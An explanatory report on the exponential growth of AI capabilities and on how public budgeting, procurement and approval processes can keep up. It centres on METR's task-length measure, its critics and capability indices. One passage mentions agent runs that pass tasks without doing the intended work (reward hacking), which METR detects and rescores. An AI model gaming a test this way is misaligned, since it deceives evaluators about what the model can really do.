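# Exponential growth of AI capabilities and how public institutions can keep up

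## What is growing and what it means to keep up

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with language have improved quickly for several years, on some measures by a constant factor every few months. Public institutions such as ministries, regulators, courts and local councils take years to plan, buy, approve and legislate. When they make a decision about AI, they therefore have to consider that the technology may have changed a good deal by the time the decision takes effect.

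AI capabilities can grow substantially while a public agency is still preparing a budget request. On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal before planning any moves. People can solve all of the games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but the best AI model at the launch scored 0.50%. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). US federal agencies start to plan a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025). An agency that wanted money for an AI project in fiscal year 2028 would therefore have started planning in spring 2026 and would get the money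 in October 2027 at the earliest. When Astra's score came out, the agency would have been about to send its request to the White House budget office.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model could process a benefits claim. But by September, the models the agency knew when it began planning were no longer the best on the market, and the agency still had to wait more than a year before it could spend any money.

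### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and produces text in reply to an input. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples (pre-training), then refine it with selected data and rewards for good answers (post-training). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

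An agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser or a file store, that works through a task in many steps with little human help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three layers: a model generates outputs, an agent can also select and carry out actions, and a deployed service adds infrastructure, permissions and an organisation responsible for it. A change in the software around a model can matter as much as a new model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. An institution that buys or approves a model is therefore also buying or approving the system around it.

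A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, others of software faults that the system has to repair. Benchmarks become less useful over time. If the questions end up in a model's training data, its score rises without any gain in ability, and once the leading models all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), states that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release.

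A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. Models lose this status quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, four laboratories released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and each model briefly led on capability benchmarks before the next one overtook it. An institution that signs a contract for a specific frontier model may therefore be using an ordinary one some months later.

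### Exponential growth and curves that resemble it

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The usual way to write this is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/D)

where x0 is the value at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time, in the same unit as t. When t equals D, the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis stands for multiplication by a fixed factor, exponential growth is a straight line.

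A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year, so doubling times can be compared with annual growth rates. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a Stanford estimate that the computing power behind notable AI models doubles about every 5 months. This is about 5.3-fold growth a year, within the range of roughly fourfold to sixfold that Sarma and colleagues give for frontier models.

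The same formula gives the change during a delay. If an institution needs L months to turn a decision into a working system, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). According to an estimate cited by Bengio and colleagues, the length of software task that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. Over the 18-month lead time of a US budget, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(18/7), or about 5.9. If the doubling time were half as long, the factor would be about 35, because halving D squares the result. An error in the starting value matters less, because a start that is a quarter too low makes every later estimate only a quarter too low. For this reason Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it.

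Officials already reason this way, sometimes loosely. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*, a US transport official says model "cognition" doubles every seven months and concludes that market research from six months earlier "is no longer relevant by the time you write a contract". At that rate, capability would grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months, and whether that makes the research worthless depends on what the agency wants to buy. The seven-month figure is the doubling time for the length of software tasks models can complete, a much narrower measure than cognition.

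Two other kinds of growth are easy to confuse with exponential growth while they are young. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. An S-curve begins almost exponentially and then flattens towards a ceiling K. Its standard form is

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x0 − 1) · 2^(−t/D))

The table gives all three for a quantity that starts at 1. The linear version gains 1 every six months, the other two have a D of six months, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

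| Months | Linear | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 36 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 48 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 60 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

After six months, nobody could tell the columns apart. The linear one soon falls behind the exponential one, and people tend to be caught out by the change. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a British entrepreneur describes the experience as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything". The S-curve is harder to detect because at 18 months it is less than 7% below the exponential, a gap that a modest measurement error would hide.

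An S-curve's growth rate at any moment is the exponential rate multiplied by the share of room left below the ceiling, 1 − x/K, where x is the current level and K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the curve grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and at half the ceiling it grows at half that rate. Early data therefore fit both an exponential and an S-curve, and they contain almost no information about where the ceiling is or whether there is one. To judge that, an analyst needs other evidence, for instance about the money, chips and electricity that the growth consumes.

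Some measures have a built-in maximum. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in 162 days, which is almost seven doublings, so the formula would give it a doubling time of about 23 days. One more doubling would require a score of 125%. Any percentage score has to flatten near 100, whatever happens to the ability behind it. A doubling time therefore makes sense only for a quantity that can keep doubling, such as task length or the amount of computing power.

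### Capability, deployment and effect

Capability is what a model can do in a test. Deployment is its use in real work. Effect is what changes for the public: how long people wait, how many decisions are wrong, and what a service costs. For example, GAO reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs acquired language-processing software to analyse veterans' survey responses and benefits claims. For such software, capability is the share of test claims it reads correctly, deployment is the number of live claims staff run through it, and effect is whether veterans receive correct decisions sooner. If most of the wait came from missing medical records, better software might not shorten it at all.

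Sarma and colleagues use much the same division to explain why experts appear to contradict one another. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different things.

Tests account for part of the difference between AI's measured capability and its practical effect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well under controlled conditions but worse in real ones, because many tests are outdated or narrow, or have leaked into training data. The task-length measure reported in the news also usually refers to tasks that an agent completes only half the time, and Coast FM points out that a business that handed its operations to such an agent would not last long. Organisations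 account for the rest of the difference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that capability makes productivity possible but does not guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the institutions and markets that adopt the technology.

It is uncertain how long this gap will last. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories began adopting electricity. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, and warn planners not to assume that the old delays will hold for AI. The warning is fair, but the electricity figure measures the time from adoption to effect, while the ChatGPT figure measures the time from release to first use. A technology can easily gain users quickly and still take decades to produce results. A seven-month doubling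 time for a capability is thus no evidence that use or public benefit also doubles every seven months.

### Three things to keep up with

Here, an institution keeps up if its decisions still fit the technology when they take effect. A tax office, for example, does not have to grow exponentially to do this, but it may have to keep up with three different things.

One is the institution's own use of AI, whose timing it largely controls. It forgoes better or cheaper service while it waits, but if it hurries, it may use a system it does not understand to make bad decisions about people.

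An agency also has to keep up with how everyone else uses AI, and it can't control the timing. Bengio and colleagues find that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, though data on how common it is remain limited, and that attackers linked to states use AI tools in cyber operations. Lawful use can also strain an office, because a resident can draft an appeal with a chatbot in far less time than a caseworker needs to answer it. All of these people can adopt AI without running a tender, and an agency that bans AI from its own offices will still receive their messages.

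Legislatures and regulators are most concerned with whether rules keep up, and they face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A rule made early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may come after serious harm. Sarma and colleagues would choose which stage to watch by subject. Safety and security measures would respond to capability, since a dangerous capability can do damage before many people have it, while labour and education policy would respond to effects that economists can observe. It is also hard to keep the evidence current. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, needed two interim updates that year.

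### The ordinary path of a government system

A government system usually begins with a team that describes a need and asks for money. In the United States, the agency sends its request to the White House budget office, which may cut it. The President then submits a budget to Congress, and the agency cannot spend until Congress has acted. According to the US Department of Education's *Budget Process*, agencies carry out the current year's budget, seek funds for the next and plan the one after that at the same time. Staff who plan an AI system therefore have to describe it before they know what products will be available when they can buy it.

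Next, officials buy the system. They define requirements, study the market, invite offers, compare them, negotiate and sign a contract. GAO finds that this process produces deliberate decisions and contract terms that reflect the agency's requirements, but that it can be lengthy. Agencies can get AI sooner when a vendor includes it without being asked. The General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, acquired software to track building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that the agency had not required. In such cases the contract may have no terms about AI, which raises the agency's risk of unexpected costs or of a model that becomes less reliable over time.

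US guidance requires an authorization to operate, a formal approval from a responsible official, before an AI system goes into use. A pilot normally comes before full service. In the UK, *Assurance and approvals for agile delivery of digital services* (2026), guidance from NISTA, the authority that reviews major government projects, sets out the stages: discovery (research into what users need), alpha (prototypes), a private beta for invited users, a public beta, the live service and eventually retirement. Assessors examine the service at the end of alpha, before the public beta and before it goes fully live, and a service that fails an assessment does not appear on the government's website. Funding can also follow these stages. Under the Welsh manual, the Centre for Digital Public Services' *The phases of agile delivery*, teams can start with small sums to find out whether a problem is real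 and get larger ones as the service grows.

British guidance recommends this gradual method because systems built on the assumption that little would change have proved inflexible and expensive to alter. NISTA concedes that the reviews can be hard to fit in because the usual lead time for arranging one may be too long for a team that works in short cycles. The team keeps improving the service after launch, and if the service relies on a commercial model, the supplier may be changing that model too. The version the public uses may therefore differ from the one tested in the pilot and approved by the responsible official.

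## Measuring growth by the length of tasks AI can complete

The seven-month doubling time for software tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit institute that tests AI models. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need for the same work. A manager without technical training can picture a two-hour task. METR's chart of task length against release date has become one of the most quoted pieces of evidence about how fast AI is improving. It has also drawn heavy criticism, mostly about the people whose working times set the scale.

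### From a set of tasks to a doubling time

METR first chooses tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that each have a clear goal and a result that a program can check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of them take people between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven take at least eight hours. The middle group, which comes from a collection called HCAST, matters most for the results.

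METR then times paid professionals doing a task with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 110 minutes and a fourth gives up, the geometric mean is 64 minutes (the cube root of 40 × 60 × 110), and the fourth person's attempt does not count. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking that the task worked.

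Agents attempt the same tasks. METR connects a model to software that gives it tools, adjusts that software on a small practice set, and runs each task in the main set several times. The current description gives six runs per task, while METR (2026), in a summary of the statistical model, gives eight as typical. Each run passes or fails. Staff look for runs in which the agent passed without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking, and rescore them. This process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not test every model, so an official who looks up a new product may find no figure for it.

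The next step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures of each agent:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds at it, and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

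The table shows invented data for one agent, with five tasks at each of five lengths and six runs per task. The fit gives h = 64 minutes and b = 0.97.

| Human time | Runs passed, of 30 | Share passed | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 28 | 93% | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 24 | 80% | 79% |
| 64 minutes | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 6 | 20% | 21% |
| 1,024 minutes | 2 | 7% | 6% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, the formula becomes t = h · 4^(−1/b), which is about 15 minutes for this agent. Someone who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five should therefore give it tasks of about 15 minutes or less, although its headline figure is over an hour.

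The 80% figure can also mislead, because it can fall when an agent improves on long tasks. METR (2026) points out that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If the agent in the table had passed 10 of the longest runs instead of two, with its other results unchanged, its 50% horizon would rise to about 100 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall to about 11 minutes. It would then appear less reliable on short tasks, even though its results on them were the same.

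Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Suppose the agent in the table is the third of four that came out six months apart, with horizons of 16, 28, 64 and 120 minutes. The base-2 logarithms are 4.0, 4.8, 6.0 and 6.9, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.165 a month. A rise of 1 in a base-2 logarithm is a doubling, so the doubling time is 1/0.165, or about six months.

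If every human time in this example were double the true value, every true horizon would be half the measured one. Each logarithm would fall by 1, so the line would move down but keep the same slope. The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task. If the times were double the true value for tasks measured at 16 minutes and eight times the true value for tasks measured at two hours, the first and last agents would have true horizons of 8 and 15 minutes. At that rate the horizon would take about 20 months to double. Much of the argument about METR's chart is about which of these two kinds of error the human times contain.

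### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. A later version of their paper puts the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes. Officials still quote the seven-month figure, which mostly describes models that no agency would buy today.

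In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although this comparison uses the old estimates for the oldest models. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 (95% interval: 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for models since 2024.

With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new estimate is a fifth shorter, mostly because of a reasonable change in the tasks. Although the models had not changed, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

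By early 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time (Cotra, 2026). Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and there were hardly any longer ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements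 above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

For about half a year, METR's chart could show that a new model was beyond the range of the test, but not how far beyond. An agency that saw two models at 20 and 30 hours on the chart during that period would have had no good reason to prefer the second.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR found that some capabilities are still growing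 exponentially.

The table converts METR's estimates of the doubling time into growth over 18 months, the lead time of a US federal budget.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 5.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 (old tasks) | 165 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 18-fold |
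| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 73-fold |

Even January's 95% interval for models since 2023 ranges from 11-fold to 35-fold growth. I would not put any single number from the right-hand column in a business case. It is safer to plan with January's estimated doubling time of about four months for models since 2023 and check whether the decision still makes sense at seven months. All these figures also depend on the assumption that growth is exponential, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four different curves fit the January data about equally well.

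The November update also tested work that calls for judgement, and models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a program can check them, so growth is probably fastest on tasks like those in METR's original set.

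### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own, but METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon therefore does not directly measure an agent's running time or cost.

An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success differs from task to task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. This is fairly good news for an office that wants to use an agent, because staff can find out by trial which tasks it reliably completes. It also means that rerunning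 a failed task will often waste money.

Repeating a short task many times does not make it a long one. If a council has 1,000 letters to answer and each takes an hour, an agent faces a thousand one-hour tasks, because the letters do not depend on one another. METR gives the contrasting example of a person repairing a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only given what they have already tried. In public administration, the nearest equivalent might be an investigation in which each document determines which one to request next.

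METR compares the people it times to measure task length with new employees or freelancers, because they do not know the project and have no colleagues to ask. An experienced official who knows the case files, the legislation and the applicant will often need far less time for the same task. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do a full day of that official's work.

METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, so a model's time horizon doesn't show what share of jobs it can do. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can complete eight-hour programming tasks might manage only tasks of a few minutes in other kinds of work. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons OpenAI and Google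 observe in their own work are many times shorter than those that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart.

### Criticism of the human times

In the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's graph "cannot be saved". The flaws he describes are mostly real, and he takes several of them from METR's own papers. He is less convincing on how much they change the result. The best evidence on that point is *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in these times from failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried and tasks whose times METR estimated, then recalculated the horizons and doubling times.

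Witkin first complains that METR timed too few people. For the 97 HCAST tasks it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Many came from the same individuals, whom METR had recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin expects the resulting uncertainty to be enormous, and he points out that METR's published intervals leave it out, because METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and runs at random while keeping the human times fixed. But when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. Three people are too few to give a reliable time for one task, but a horizon depends on many tasks, and errors in different directions partly cancel.

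This cancellation does not help if METR's recruits differ from other engineers as a group. When ErnestScribbler shifted all the human times by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which is 320 minutes in METR's January data, could then be anywhere from about two hours and 20 minutes to more than 12 hours. Finding the true value within this range would require a different sample of people, not another analysis of the same data.

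METR's figures for how long people take are least reliable for long tasks. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the designer of one task reports that METR's data give 18 hours for its easy version and 10 hours for its hard one. Errors like this would have mattered little in 2024, when leading models failed at nearly all long tasks, but by 2026 the time horizons measured for the best models depended on those tasks.

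Witkin's objection to the hourly pay is more doubtful. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, and he argues that they earned more by working slowly. METR also offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest person on a task, but he considers the speed bonus too unlikely to matter. By his own figures, that bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. Someone paid $75 an hour would therefore get $300 for being fastest on a task that takes four hours on average. With three people per task, an average participant has about a one in three chance of winning the bonus, which gives it an expected value of about $100, while an extra hour of slow work earns $75. Some participants may well have taken their time, but the pay scheme did not clearly reward it.

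Excluding people who gave up on a task from its human time causes an error in the opposite direction, because their failure suggests that the task was harder than the successful times imply. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original data, only 286 succeeded. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* goes further and argues that an agent should be compared with how often people actually succeed at tasks of the same length. METR gives little weight to such comparisons because its participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

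Witkin's third objection is that models may have seen the answers in training, since about a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have solutions on the public internet. He estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks METR used carry some risk of this. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks in the original data were between one and four hours long, the range that decided the horizons of the best models in 2025. Since the topics of those tasks are public, a developer could train for them, perhaps without intending to.

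ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changes only the human times, so it cannot settle whether models remembered answers. In a small experiment, METR gave models and people a few real issues from one of its internal code repositories. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* reports that the models' results matched those on the main set of tasks. If models had succeeded on the main set largely by remembering answers, they should have done worse on the internal issues. But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect on the trend, and newer models have had more opportunity to see published solutions. I find this the hardest of Witkin's objections to dismiss.

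In the same experiment, the engineers who maintained the repository solved its issues 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders METR had hired, and the models' performance matched the main results only when compared with the outsiders' times. A task that METR counts as five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. This is consistent with METR's description of the horizon as the time someone new to the work would need, but the chart alone doesn't show how large the difference is. An agency that wants to know whether an agent could replace an experienced developer should divide the published horizon accordingly.

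These errors are less serious for an agency that wants to know when a capability will arrive. If all the horizon estimates are too high by the same factor, every level of capability arrives later than predicted by the same amount of time. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of 2.3 means a delay of about five months, and a factor of 18 means a delay of about a year and a half. An agency planning a system for 2029 could allow for either delay.

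Witkin replies that the factor is not the same for all tasks. He suspects that expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, so if METR timed real experts, the times for long tasks would fall most and growth would look slower. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's January data, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or about one every five months. To put rough limits on the slowdown, suppose the short times were exactly right and the long ones were 5 to 18 times too long. Then 2.3 to 4.2 of those doublings would disappear, and the horizon would have doubled every 8 to 14 months. Even at this much slower pace, it would grow 2.5-fold to fivefold over an 18-month budget cycle.

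The true effect is probably smaller, because the human times for short tasks are also inflated. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin correctly cites this as proof that the human times are inflated, but inflated times for short tasks also make the early horizons too high, which offsets some of the effect of inflated times for long tasks.

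ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans therefore affects the measured speed of growth less than METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which altered it by a fifth.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between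 GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 fell within this easier range, but the growth since then has been from about one hour upwards, where longer tasks are steadily harder.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of tasks AI can complete differs greatly between them. Witkin gives this little weight. In a reply published by Transformer, he says that people also guessed many of the task times in those comparisons, and that developers train their models for the same tests. If so, the other trends share some of the original trend's errors and support it less than the same number of independent trends would.

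ErnestScribbler could not test one remaining objection, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones, and correcting them would raise the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones. AI would then be improving faster than METR reports, which is the opposite of what Witkin expects. Testing this would require knowing which people attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that data.

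## Testing whether the growth is exponential

METR's chart measures AI ability in minutes, a quantity that can double. Most other charts of AI progress use percentages or index points, for which "exponential" has no fixed meaning. Anyone testing a claim of exponential growth therefore has to check the unit on the vertical axis before looking at the shape of the curve.

### Measures that can double

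Suppose three successive models answer 50%, 73% and 88% of an exam's questions correctly. Progress seems to slow when measured by the score, which rises by 23 points and then by 15, while the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) grow by a constant factor of about 2.7, from 1 to 2.7 to 7.3. Both descriptions are accurate. The exam results are enough to rank the three models, but not to determine whether the second step was larger than the first, because nobody knows how much ability a percentage point represents at each part of the scale.

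Task length and price have natural units with a true zero, so a doubling in minutes is also a doubling in hours, and a halving in dollars is also a halving in euros at a constant exchange rate. These units measure human working time or money, though, so an agent whose time horizon doubles may be worth more or less than twice as much to an employer. METR (2026), in a July note on metrics of model ability, treats a score as rising with expenditure, which may be money, time or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). To compare an agent's spending with a person's, an analyst has to convert both into one unit, such as dollars.

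### How a capability index works

A single benchmark covers only part of the range of ability. Early models score near zero on a hard test and recent ones score near 100% on an easy test, so neither test can show the whole trend. A capability index joins many tests into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing candidates who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

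p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When θ equals b, p is one half. A program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the recorded answers. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough to compare the models on one scale.

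Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = e^(a(θ − b))

The table follows one question with a = 1 while the ability of the best model rises by one unit a year.

| Year | θ − b | Chance of success | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 0.14 |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 20 |

Ability rises in a straight line, the chance of success follows an S-curve, and the odds of success grow exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 a year. If ability rises by g units a year, the odds double every ln 2/(a · g) years, which is about 8 months for this question and about 4 months for a question with a = 2. A straight line on a capability index therefore means that the odds of success on a fixed question grow exponentially, but the doubling time differs between questions.

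METR's curve for the chance of success has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task length as the difficulty. A straight line on the ECI and a steep exponential curve in task length can therefore show the same progress. If one briefing uses the line to show steady improvement and another uses the curve to show an explosion, officials should check whether the briefings differ only in their choice of axis.

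The zero point of an index is arbitrary, so a percentage difference between scores does not measure how much more capable one model is than another. Epoch AI scales its mathematics index to match the ECI, so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which is 15% higher. The same data would support scores of 30 and 50, a difference of 67%. The distances between models also depend on the assumption that every question follows the same S-shaped function. A different function could keep the same ranking but stretch some gaps and shrink others, which could bend a straight trend.

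Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the ECI moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Later that month, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two ranked highest on the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Predicting results that the curve has not seen

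Some trend line will seem to fit almost any rising series. A stricter test is to fit the curve to only the earlier results and check how well it predicts the later ones.

Suppose four leading models, released six months apart, have time horizons of 10, 18, 32 and 56 minutes. A straight line predicts 67 minutes for the next model, while exponential growth predicts about 100. If the next model's hidden result is 150 minutes, the exponential prediction was closer but still too low. One miss could be chance. If the next few models also came out above the prediction, growth would be faster than exponential.

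In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the index of mathematical ability, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. Epoch AI compared eight curves, in which t is time and the other letters are parameters fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
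|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | a line with at most one break | changes once, at a date set by the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by equal steps |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
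| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | rises by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | becomes infinite at the date t0 |

The names in this table are easy to misread because the indices and the logarithm of task length are already logarithmic kinds of scale. The single line is therefore what people usually mean by exponential AI progress. The curve called exponential describes much faster growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

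Epoch AI fitted each curve to a short run of early data, with at least four or five points, and measured how far its predictions were from all the later results. It then added the next result to the early data and repeated the test. It also measured the errors for the next result alone and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having decided beforehand to rely mainly on the six-month errors. To check whether a curve had won by chance, it reran the comparison after dropping single results or a tenth of the data at a time. If another curve beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch AI counted it among the best too.

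On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 was faster than a single line would predict. Across the three, two lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. For task length, that would shorten a doubling time of nine months to between three and four and a half months. Epoch AI warns that the division between the two groups is not clean, because developers changed several things about their models within the same few months.

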